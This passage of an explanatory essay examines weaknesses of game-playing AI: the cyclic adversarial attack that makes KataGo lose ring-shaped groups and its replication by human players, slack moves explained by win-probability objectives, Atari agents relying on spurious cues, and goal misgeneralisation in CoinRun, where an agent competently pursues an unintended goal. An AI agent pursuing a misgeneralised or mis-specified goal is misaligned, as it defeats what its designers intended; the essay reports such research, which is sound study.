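Training the pass adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the estimated compute used to train KataGo. The cyclic adversary took 2,223 days, or 14.0%. The estimate for KataGo is a minimum, so the true percentages are probably lower.

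The cyclic adversary played only about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million. Each game took a lot of compute because the victim searched so heavily towards the end of training. An earlier version had won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, after using 7.6% as much compute as KataGo's training.

Fourteen per cent is a lot for an attack, but the cyclic adversary is still a weak Go player. Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, which ranked it around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

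These human opponents had an advantage because the adversary's search predicted their replies as if they were KataGo, so some of its plans depended on mistakes they were unlikely to make. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the humans would have helped the adversary much, because it often did badly even against other versions of KataGo.

The results are non-transitive. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this. A 97.3% win rate would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, which is already rated far above the best human, so a novice should have almost no chance against the adversary.

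KataGo is a clear exception to the argument, made in earlier theoretical work, that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. If that were so, such cycles would pose little risk to strong self-play programs.

### Attacks on other programs and by human players

Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000 visits. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was also still predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs often replied differently.

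The low win rates don't show whether the other programs misjudged rings less often or just built them less often. David Wu tested the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings, and reports in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that all three misjudged the rings badly. *Adversarial policies in Go* also lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable, along with a program the researchers built on a different kind of network.

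Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He then used it without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else, which was the strongest program available on the Go server at the time. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

Pelrine's win over KataGo follows much the same stages as the adversary's games. By move 36, he has a group for KataGo to surround. At move 95, KataGo's best local move also completes the ring. By move 122, Pelrine has surrounded the ring, and KataGo resigns at move 210.

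In another game, Pelrine gave the server program nine free stones at the start and still won. A professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone.

Pelrine is a strong amateur, and a human needs skill to carry out the attack. The attacker has to keep the inner group alive, build the outer wall and hold enough territory elsewhere that capturing the ring wins the game. But other players have since used the attack against several programs, so it can't depend on one exact sequence of moves or on access to the victim's network.

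### The dispute over "superhuman"

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the best Go program isn't superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it repeatedly. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Wang's co-authors, as saying that people had been "far too hasty" in attributing superhuman intelligence to machines.

One reader of the post objected that a computer had found the strategy by training extensively against KataGo, and people had only carried it out. The author replied that chess players also use computers to prepare for an opponent, but they have to remember what they learned and apply it at the board, so the win is still theirs. The reader answered that a win after unlimited practice against an exact simulation of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, would at least be a borderline case.

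Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "superhuman". The word can mean that a program beats the best people in ordinary games, which KataGo still does, or that no person can beat it, which isn't true of KataGo. The comparison with chess preparation also leaves out that KataGo's network doesn't change between games. A human opponent who lost a huge ring in the first game would watch for it in the second, but against KataGo the same plan could work for Pelrine 14 times.

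### Does KataGo understand when a group is safe?

Marcus had long suspected that AlphaGo relied on massive data without deeply understanding the game, and he saw Pelrine's wins as support for this. On this view, KataGo has no real concept of a safe group. It usually gives the right answer because it was trained on so many positions, but it fails when a position is strange enough.

This explains why KataGo can miss something a beginner would see, but not why it fails only in certain positions. In the comments on the post, Wu compares positions in which a black group surrounds white stones. KataGo misjudges the position when the black group links up with itself, but judges it correctly when the group doesn't, even if the white stones still can't escape.

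Wang and colleagues ran similar tests. In one position from a real game, they broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. This didn't change which groups were alive or dead, how many liberties they had, or what the best moves were. But many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently. The boards were equally unusual, so the closed ring must have caused the difference.

KataGo therefore seems to have a rule for group safety that is nearly correct but fails on rings. Wu suspects that the network counts some of a ring's liberties more than once. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so self-play would have given the network few examples from which to learn a better rule. He is more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

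About 40% of the way through its training, the adversary was using a different method to beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It captured large groups with few liberties left, and most of those groups did not form rings. This method almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo's network apparently evaluates several kinds of large group incorrectly, and search has the most trouble correcting its errors about rings.

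Go is so large that any fixed program will have weaknesses, but this doesn't explain why a beginner-level program can beat KataGo, or why several independently developed programs fail on the same kind of group. Wang and colleagues agree that KataGo must have some weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach, but those weaknesses could have been so subtle that only a stronger player could use them.

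KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training. The original adversary then stopped winning, but newly trained ones succeeded with variations on the cyclic attack. One of them won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024).

The evidence best supports the view that KataGo has learned a nearly correct rule for judging whether groups are safe, with a few serious gaps. This makes it much more useful for reviewing games than it would be with no concept of safety at all. It still judges ordinary groups very well, but a player should count the liberties by hand when a large group closes into a ring, even if KataGo gives one result a 99% probability.

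## Pointless-looking moves by programs that are winning

KataGo loses its ring-shaped groups because it misjudges the board. Strong programs also play moves that look pointless in games they go on to win, and these can be mistaken for further blind spots. In Go they give away points, and in chess they move pieces back and forth when they could force checkmate.

A pointless-looking move by a winning program has three possible causes. The program's objective may reward every win equally, so that an untidy win scores as well as a clean one. Its estimated chances of winning after several different moves may all be so close to 100% that small random errors decide which one it plays. The third possibility, and the only one that is a failure to understand the game, is that the program misjudges the position and overlooks the harm the move does.

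### A choice between two winning moves

Suppose a Go program is choosing between move A, which wins by one point with probability 0.995, and move B, which wins by twenty points with probability 0.994. Most people would play B, but an agent that maximises its chance of winning plays A, which is the right choice for that objective.

A small bonus λ for each point of the margin can reverse the choice without changing the program's estimates of how either move will turn out. If we ignore the rare losses, A is worth 0.995 + λ and B is worth 0.994 + 20λ, so B is worth more once λ exceeds about 0.00005. With λ = 0.0001, A scores 0.9951 and B scores 0.9960.

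This assumes exact estimates. If each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.002, the program without the bonus will rate B above A about 36% of the time, even though A is slightly safer. More accurate estimates would remove this noise, but the program would then play the one-point win every time.

Suppose instead that KataGo misjudges the position. It has a ring of stones in danger and could save it with move C, but it treats the ring as safe. It therefore estimates that C wins with probability 0.994 by 39 points, and that move D, elsewhere on the board, wins with probability 0.995 by 40. D actually loses the game, and a bonus for winning by more points would only make D look better to KataGo.

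### Slack moves in Go

Go players call a move slack if it is safe but gains less than it could. AlphaGo became known for such moves. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie by half a point, the smallest possible margin, in the first game of their match. Demis Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning rather than its margin of victory (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

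A close game can also end by half a point, so the result doesn't by itself show that AlphaGo gave points away. Hassabis's description of the objective is better evidence, because it implies that the program would give up points for even a tiny increase in its chance of winning. The earlier match against Lee Sedol provides no evidence about margins, because every game ended in a resignation.

Some slack moves do make a win safer. The professional An Younggil described AlphaGo's move 80 in the first game against Lee as slack. In *Four More Games*, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing Lee's remaining chances in that area. If so, the move was like A in the example. Kierulf couldn't confirm this because he didn't have AlphaGo's evaluation of the move.

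Other slack moves may not make the win any safer. When several moves are certain to win, the program's objective doesn't favor the one that keeps the most points.

### Odd moves after the estimate drops

The same objective can also make a losing program play strangely. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of its fourth game against Lee. The odd moves began after its estimate of its winning chances fell at move 87, well after it had misread the position.

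The physicist Mile Gu, quoted by 9to5Google, explains that when every reasonable move has a low chance of winning, a program that maximises this chance plays moves that would put it ahead unless the opponent finds the one correct reply. If the opponent finds it, the program falls further behind, but a loss by thirty points counts the same as a loss by one.

The search probably contributed too. The 2016 version of AlphaGo combined its value network's estimates with the results of quick simulated games. If a simulated opponent sometimes fails to answer an obvious threat, making the threat appears to improve the program's chances. SmartGo's *Wishful Thinking*, an analysis of the game, argues that the value network would rate the position as worse after such an exchange, but that the program doesn't give the network's estimate priority over the simulations. Lee would not have missed those replies.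 The objective therefore favoured risky moves, and poor estimates made those moves look better than they were.

Against a weaker opponent, gambling that they will make a mistake can be correct. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, discusses Leela Chess Zero's strange moves in odds games, where it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. The post begins with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing each option a third of the time is safe against anyone, but it doesn't exploit a player who chooses rock too often. Similarly, when a program is far behind, its best practical chance may be a move that a perfect opponent would refute.

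An older way to make a losing Go program play sensibly is to let it adjust the komi internally until it would have a good chance of winning. The program then plays solid moves that would lose the real game by a few points, and it can catch up if the opponent makes a mistake. SmartGo uses this technique, but its developer expected it to work badly for AlphaGo, whose value network had learned to predict who would win, not by how many points.

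### Won chess games that go on too long

A chess program trained by the AlphaZero method gets +1 for a win, whether checkmate comes in ten moves or a hundred. Users of Leela, one such program, noticed that it often delayed the end of won games. In the forum thread *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, one user points out that chess doesn't reward speed. If a win in 100 moves were worth 1 point, one in 90 moves 1.1 and one in 80 moves 1.2, Leela would learn to checkmate earlier.

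Another thread, *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, suggests that endgame tablebases may contribute. A table that records only whether a position is won doesn't distinguish a mate in 10 from a mate in 30. One user suggests that tables giving the true distance to mate might help. These explanations come from users, not controlled tests, though they fit the training objective.

The training labels are known in a better-documented case. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks to play without search. The networks learned from positions in 10 million human games, labelled with Stockfish 16's evaluations. Their training included no self-play, so self-play can't explain any pointless-looking moves they make when winning.

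For each legal move, the network predicts which of 128 equal bins, covering the range from 0% to 100%, contains Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. The top bin starts at about 99.2%, so moves with winning chances of 99.5% and 99.4% both fall into it. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of its usual score. Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these to 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in five got the same label.

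In one game against a human, the smallest network built by Ruoss and colleagues could force mate in three moves with a knight check. It played a different knight check that led to mate in five. That move still wins, but the network has no record of its earlier moves, so it may start on one winning plan and switch to another a move later. Ruoss and colleagues report that their agent sometimes failed to win such games, because small chances of a mistake add up as a game gets longer. At a hypothetical error rate of 0.5% per move, 40 unnecessary moves would spoil about 18% of wins (1 − 0.995⁴⁰).

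Both harmless causes apply here. All forced mates get the same label, and the differences between the network's predictions for those moves are mostly error.

Wandering is especially risky for this network because a chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and the network isn't given a record of which positions have already occurred. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that sets a move's value to 50% if it would complete the third repetition. The agent still can't plan ahead to stop an opponent from forcing a repetition.

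### Rewarding margin and speed

KataGo's objective includes the score. To the usual +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, Wu added the term

$$u_{\text{score}}(x) = c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

where *x* is the final margin, *b* is the width of the board, and *x*₀ is the margin that the network expects at the start of the search. The weight *c* was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 afterwards.

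The curve is steepest around *x*₀ and flattens on both sides. KataGo therefore benefits mostly from likely improvements on its expected score and gets little extra for pursuing a huge but improbable gain. Wu wanted the program to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. To get final scores, KataGo plays its training games to the end, whereas AlphaZero allowed resignation.

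If *x*₀ is 10 points and *c* is 0.4 on a full-size board, the score term is about −0.11 for move A and +0.12 for move B. Adding the ordinary win and loss values of 0.990 and 0.988 gives totals of about 0.88 and 1.11. The score term therefore does much more than break ties. By the same arithmetic, KataGo would still choose B if B gave it only a 0.91 chance of winning.

A contributor to *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a 2016 thread on the forum Life in 19x19, proposed a more cautious rule. The program would maximise its margin only among moves whose winning chances are almost equal to the best. With the contributor's example tolerance of 0.01 percentage points, it would still play A, because the winning chances of A and B differ by 0.1 percentage points. With a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points, it would play B.

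The same contributor argued that extra points could protect against blind spots. A player with a twenty-point lead can misread a ten-point corner and still win, so building a margin may make sense even for a program whose only goal is to win. But a lead protects only against mistakes smaller than the lead, and a captured ring is often worth much more.

The Leela Chess Zero announcement *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced a new output for the chess program's network, the moves-left head, which predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers planned to use it to steer the search towards shorter wins and reduce what they called "shuffling". They also wanted to apply this preference in training games, so that the network might learn to avoid shuffling even when the search ignored the new output. They were only beginning to train such networks, so neither effect had been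 shown yet.

A program could favor quicker wins by subtracting, say, 0.0001 from a move's estimated winning chance for each move left to play. If two moves each have an estimated winning chance of 0.998, but one leaves 12 moves to play and the other 40, their scores become 0.9968 and 0.9940, and the program takes the quicker win.

### Changing the objective to find the cause

These repairs can also help identify the cause of the odd moves. A tester leaves the network as it is and changes only how the program chooses among moves. If the odd moves stop, the network already had the information it needed, and the cause was either the objective or noise.

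Ruoss and colleagues' repair comes close to this test. When the network gives all of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the program uses Stockfish to confirm that they are that good and then plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. The repair leaves the network's estimate of who is winning unchanged and adds a consistent plan from Stockfish. But Stockfish also adds its own chess knowledge, so the repair doesn't show that the network could have finished the game unaided.

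The tester can tell noise from an indifferent objective by keeping the original objective and improving the estimates. In Go, one way is to average the network's output over the board's eight rotations and reflections. If the eight errors were independent, averaging would reduce the chance of rating B above A from 36% to 16%. But the program would then play A more reliably, so anyone who objected to the one-point win would still have to change the objective.

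If the odd moves continue under the new objective, misjudgement is the likely cause, but it is also possible that the network never learned to estimate what the new objective rewards. AlphaGo's value network, for example, couldn't start maximising points, because its training never required it to estimate them. An objective that ignores points may therefore leave gaps in a program's knowledge that show only in a handicap game or under a different komi.

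The most direct way to tell whether a pointless-looking move is a mistake is to check whether it changes the result under correct play. A slack move or a delayed mate still leaves the program winning, so it counts as correct in the sense used for solved games, but failing to rescue a ring of stones turns a win into a loss. A preference for points doesn't explain or fix KataGo's errors. Its training included a score term, yet it still loses rings, and when it passed too early it was predicting a large winning margin.

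AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee contains both kinds of move. A bonus for score margin might well have produced calmer play after move 87, but there is little reason to think it would have corrected the misreading at move 79.

### Why win rates hide the difference

A win rate counts a half-point win the same as a fifty-point win, and a mate after 20 moves the same as one after 80. Slack moves and delays don't affect it unless they eventually lose the game. Noise in choosing among moves that are nearly certain to win rarely leads to a loss, and misjudgements barely change the win rate when the positions that cause them are rare.

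Resignations can also hide a program's failure to finish won games. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached a rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest one possible reason is that humans tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on and give the network time to spoil its win. They also suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's tactical mistakes more severely. They didn't test which explanation was right.

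Puzzle scores have the opposite problem. In their puzzle test, an answer counts only if every move matches the listed solution, so a network that plays a slower forced mate fails the puzzle even though it would win the game. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses both measures for BT4, a recent Leela network. Without search, BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100, and the researchers also tested it on 85,000 puzzles with forced mates in one to five moves. The five wins are almost no evidence of how cleanly it finishes a game. The puzzles are better evidence, but a tester would have to check whether each wrong answer still wins to separate delays from misjudgements.

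## Video-game agents that score well for the wrong reason

An agent's score doesn't show which features of the game it relies on. In a video game, a tester can find out by changing one feature without retraining the agent. If the score drops sharply even though the game has become no harder, the agent was relying on something that the change removed.

Researchers run many of these tests on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. The agent receives the screen's pixels and the game's score. Any opponent in the game follows a short fixed program, so self-play can't have caused the agent's errors. Nobody has trained an adversary to find them, either.

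### The intervention test

The tester changes the game in a way that should make it easier for a person or leave the difficulty unchanged. An agent trained only on the original game then plays both versions. If it scores lower on the changed version, the drop needs an explanation other than added difficulty.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 such changes. The games' source code is proprietary, so they overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs. They measure the effect as a performance change,

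$$PC = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

where *M* and *M′* are a player's scores in the original and the changed game, and *R* and *R′* are the scores from pressing buttons at random. A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means the player now does no better than chance. The random scores matter because a change can make points easier to get for everyone. In the game Asterix, replacing the hero with his friend Obelix raises the random score from about 219 to 2,063.

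### Early cases: Breakout and Amidar

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a standard agent on the normal game and then moved the paddle slightly up the screen. A person would hardly notice the change, but the agent failed to adapt. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to look for changes that standard agents handle badly, but the failure was real and prompted others to test agents in the same way.

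Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) made the approach more systematic in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Amidar, a game in which the player paints the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. They rebuilt it so that they could edit one element at a time, such as moving an enemy or filling in one line segment, and found that small edits were enough to lower a trained agent's score. They also separated situations that the agent could have reached by playing differently from situations that no play could produce. Errors in reachable situations are more serious, just as a bad answer to a legal Go position matters more if an opponent can bring the position about.

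### Pong and the opponent's paddle

Pong is table tennis with two paddles, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered that trained agents use the height of the computer's paddle in this way. The researchers could see and correct the problem because they had built agents whose decisions pass through quantities that people can read, such as the relation between two objects.

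A common way to inspect a network is to map the parts of the screen that most affect its choice. In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles. Blüml and colleagues point out that this misleads viewers, because the map for an agent that understood the game would look the same. The maps show that the opponent's paddle matters to the network, but not that the network uses the paddle to estimate where the ball is.

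To test this, they made the opponent's paddle stand still whenever the ball travelled towards the agent. The ball moved as before and the agent's task was the same, but the paddle's position no longer indicated the ball's height. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, had won by 18 points on average, but after the change they lost by 15. For agents trained with another method, IMPALA, the average winning margin fell only from 9 points to 6.

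This change is better evidence than a change of colour because every object on the screen still looks the way it did in training, and only the relation between the paddle and the ball is new. Unfamiliar combinations of positions could still cause some of the drop, but an agent that followed the ball itself should have coped with those.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar case, a competitive Pong agent that constantly attends to the opponent's paddle and the scoreboard. Neither is necessary for winning, since the computer opponent plays the same way whatever the score.

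### Easier versions of other games

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games, with one to four changes to each game. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second, and they played each version 30 times. For 15 of the games, the researchers also recruited people online to play. DQN, the oldest of the three methods used to train the agents, estimates how many future points each action will bring. These are some of the scores before and after the change.

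| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the player | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball in a new colour | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
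| Amidar: player has a different figure | 867 → 71 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 115 → 360 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Freeway is the clearest case. The player guides a chicken across a motorway, and when the cars are stopped, it only has to walk around them. Agents trained with DQN never got across. They may have learned to wait for a car to pass, which works in the original game but not when the car never moves. The failure depends on where the cars are stopped, though. In another version, with the cars stopped in different places, agents trained with PPO scored 39, more than in normal traffic, while the score for those trained with IMPALA fell to 11.

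The amount of change on the screen can't explain the collapse in PPO's Breakout score from 391 to 4. When Blüml and colleagues recoloured all the bricks, which fill much more of the screen than the paddle and ball, PPO's score rose from 391 to 413. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) controls for the amount of change in Breakout by using two recolourings that affect a similar number of pixels, one of the bricks and one of the score display and the wall above.

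An agent that fails after a colour change was not necessarily relying on a shortcut. PPO's network receives the screen in shades of grey, so a new colour reaches it as a new brightness. The agent may no longer detect the ball, even if its rule for hitting the ball is sound. The colour test then shows that the agent is fragile, but not that it was relying on the wrong thing, which the test with a still opponent does show in Pong.

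In Amidar, agents that all played the original game well depended on different visual details. Giving the player a new figure cut PPO's score by about three quarters, but giving all the enemies the same pig figure didn't hurt it. i-DQN, a variant of DQN, depended more on how the enemies looked. Its score fell from 666 to 529 with the new player figure and to 70 with the pigs. The original game's score can't show this difference, because an agent can score well by relying on either detail.

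IMPALA held up best on average, staying above expert human level across the changed games, but it still lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of its training that might explain why it did better than the other agents, but they didn't test these features separately, and IMPALA's network also differed from the other agents' networks.

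Some agents learn an explicit model of the game, use it to predict the coming frames and practise on those predictions. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five such agents by freezing their learned models and evaluating the models directly. The agents played Pong well, but their models were much weaker than their play. The paper reports similar gaps across a benchmark of 26 Atari games.

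*JAXtari* (2026), the newest work in this line of research, rebuilds the Atari games from scratch instead of overwriting the console's memory, so testers can edit the objects and rules directly. It still lists failure on trivially simplified tasks as a known problem of Atari agents.

### Do people fail these tests too?

People's scores improved in 13 of the 15 modified games. They fell slightly in BankHeist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which got a new maze. Neither change makes the game easier. Measured against random play, people lost about 37% of their performance in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, while PPO lost about 98%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the participants were tired, or that they had learned a safe route that didn't exist in the new maze, which would be the same kind of mistake the agents make.

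The comparison also favours people in several ways. They played the changed version last, after about half an hour of practice, so some of their improvement may be ordinary learning. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes on it, whereas the agents' networks were frozen. In Freeway, players could read on the information page that the cars would be stopped. The researchers also chose these 15 changes because most agents did badly on them and people seemed likely to cope. The results therefore show that such changes exist, but they don't measure how often an agent would fail on an easier version picked at random.

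The performance change also exaggerates the human gains. In Pong, people improved by 3 points, which counts as +55% because they started only slightly above random play, while IMPALA's loss of 3 points counts as −10%. The human scores are uncertain, with only eight or nine people per game, and the ranges for the two versions of Pong overlap heavily.

The raw scores are more convincing than the percentages. In every row of the table, DQN and PPO beat the participants in the original game, usually by a wide margin, but lost to them after the change. The participants had practiced for half an hour and the agents for hundreds of hours. In Freeway and Kangaroo, the difference is far too large for practice effects to explain.

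People also start with knowledge that the agents lack. They know that a ball is still a ball after it changes colour, and that a parked car won't run anyone over. An agent that starts with random parameters has to learn this from the screen and the score. This explains why people do better, but it doesn't make the agents' rules any more correct.

### Losing the skill or pursuing the wrong goal

In Pong, the agent has the same goal as before, but it misses balls that it used to return. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates a different failure, in which the agent keeps its skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

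Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. The agent runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters, and it earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often going straight past the coin. When it did touch the coin, this was usually because the coin lay on its route.

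The level generator always put the coin at the end, so the agent earned the same reward in training whether it was learning to reach the coin or to reach the end. Testing it on new levels from the same generator would not have shown which goal it had learned.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. They found it in other games too. An agent trained in a maze where the cheese was always in one corner still went to that corner after they moved the cheese.

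"Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and needn't mean that the network contains anything like an intention. A habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same runs. The word is justified because the agent reaches the end of levels it has never seen, whatever obstacles they contain.

An agent that falls into the first pit and one that runs past the coin both score zero, so a tester can't tell the two failures apart by score alone. The tester also has to measure something else, such as how often the agent reaches the end of the level, because an agent that still gets there has kept its skill.

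In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her baby. Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritize punching monkeys over the rescue. When the monkeys are removed, the way to the baby is safe, yet the agents score almost nothing. They may never have learned to reach the baby, or they may be able to climb well but have nothing left to climb towards. The scores don't show which explanation is right, so one would have to watch where the kangaroo goes.

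Another difference from CoinRun is that Kangaroo awards points for punching monkeys, so an agent that does so is pursuing what it was rewarded for. The complaint is that the score is a poor measure of what the designers had in mind. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for getting the coin but learned something else.

The distinction matters for safety because an agent that loses its skill can usually do only limited damage, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal can do much more.

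### When training on a different game works better

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) reports that an agent sometimes does better in a game after training on a different version of it than after training on the game itself. The paper compares this to a tennis player who learns the strokes indoors, without wind, and then does better outdoors than someone who practised in the wind.

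They built small grid versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout and added random disturbances to what happens after each action. If *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the original probability that an action leads from state *i* to state *j*, the new probability is

$$p'_{ij} = \frac{|S|\,p_{ij} + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_{j}\delta_{ij}}$$

where |*S*| is the number of states and each δ is a random number centred on zero. In a game with 1,000 states, a jump that used to be impossible and draws a δ of 0.5 now has a probability of about 0.0005. Each such jump is rare, but there are many of them, so PacMan or a ghost occasionally lands somewhere it couldn't normally go.

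One group of agents trained with these disturbances and the other trained without them, and both were tested with them. Bono and colleagues ran each comparison with 500 agents per group and 1,000 training games per agent. Across 60 versions of the three games, they found many cases in which the agents trained without noise scored higher on the noisy game. The same happened with some changes that are easier to interpret. For example, agents trained against randomly moving PacMan ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

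A likely reason is that noise makes it harder to learn from experience. A good move sometimes ends badly because of a random jump, so the agent needs more games to recognise it as good. The advantage might therefore shrink with much longer training, although Bono and colleagues report that it persisted until the scores levelled off.

The effect did not hold in some versions, where the agents trained with noise won. In those versions, the two groups had typically differed more in which combinations of situation and action they tried. If quiet training never takes an agent into situations that matter in the noisy game, the agent cannot learn about them. The paper reports weak to moderate correlations between exploration and reward (0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong). As the paper defines the quantities, the sign of these correlations contradicts the comparison between groups, possibly because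 of an error in the definition.

This study is consistent with the Pong result, because most of its agents store a separate value for every complete situation in a table and so can't use the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball in situations they haven't met. A further test with DQN agreed with the main finding, but only for the PacMan grids. The study does show that a difference between the training game and the test game isn't harmful in itself, since an agent can train on a simpler game and still do well if that game teaches the rule needed for the harder one.

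### Rules that training never excluded

The fault in the CoinRun case seems to lie with the people who designed the training, not with the agent. The agent received a reward at the end of every level, and nothing in its training showed that the coin was the reason. A person who had seen only those levels, and who didn't know what coins mean in games, might also have run to the end. On this view, the agent made a reasonable guess, and it is wrong to call that a misunderstanding.

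Training can even favour the wrong rule when an agent is able to memorise its levels. Bertran and colleagues compare such an agent to a speed-runner, a player who races through a familiar level without pausing to look for hazards. An agent that follows the general rule has to play carefully, which takes time, so it can do worse at the task it was set.

The argument is right about blame, but it doesn't change what the agent has learned. Someone who wants coins collected can't use an agent that runs past them, however reasonable its guess was. The argument does affect the remedy, which is for the designers to include levels where the two rules lead to different actions, or to make the intended rule easier to learn in some other way.

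The excuse is weaker for Pong, where the ball was always on the screen and returning it was always the way to win points. The agent had all the information it needed, but the opponent's paddle was a good enough substitute that the agent never had to rely on the ball alone during training.

KataGo's errors about rings are closer to the Pong case than to the CoinRun case. KataGo still plays to win under the rules it trained on, but it misjudges which groups are safe. Training could also have corrected these errors if self-play had produced enough captured rings, whereas the CoinRun levels could not have corrected the agent trained on them.

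## Why self-play and search leave the errors in place

An Atari agent learning Pong faces the same simple opponent throughout training, so the game never penalizes it for wrongly relying on the opponent's paddle. In self-play, the opponent improves whenever the program does, but KataGo, which trained this way, still loses circular groups of stones that a beginner could save.

Wang and colleagues explain why one might have expected self-play and search to remove these errors. If a habit loses games, the copy of the program playing the other side should learn to exploit it, and training should then remove the habit. Similar training against hostile inputs makes image classifiers somewhat harder to fool. An idealised form of self-play also provably converges to a strategy no opponent can exploit. Tree search should then correct whatever the network still gets wrong.

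Go also looks like an easy case for the argument. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* points out that an attacker can only make legal moves, and that a program doesn't have to give up ordinary strength to become robust, since perfect play would provide both.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The theorem concerns fictitious play, which G. W. Brown introduced in 1951. In each round, both players find the best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, then add that response to their own average. Robinson proved in the same year that in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. In these games, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

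Rock-paper-scissors shows why the averaging matters. If both players start with rock and each then plays whatever beats the opponent's last choice, they both play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and anyone who knows the sequence can beat them every time.

In fictitious play, the players respond to the whole record of past moves. If they start with rock and switch whenever two choices are equally good, they then play paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, and paper again. After ten rounds the record is four rocks, three papers and three scissors. Against a player who chooses at random in those proportions, the best response gains an average of only 0.1 per game, and after a hundred rounds the gain falls to 0.01.

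*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes a game in which responding only to the last strategy has worse results. The sequence of strategies never settles, and both the latest strategy and the average of all of them are highly exploitable.

The average strategy changes from one round to the next as follows:

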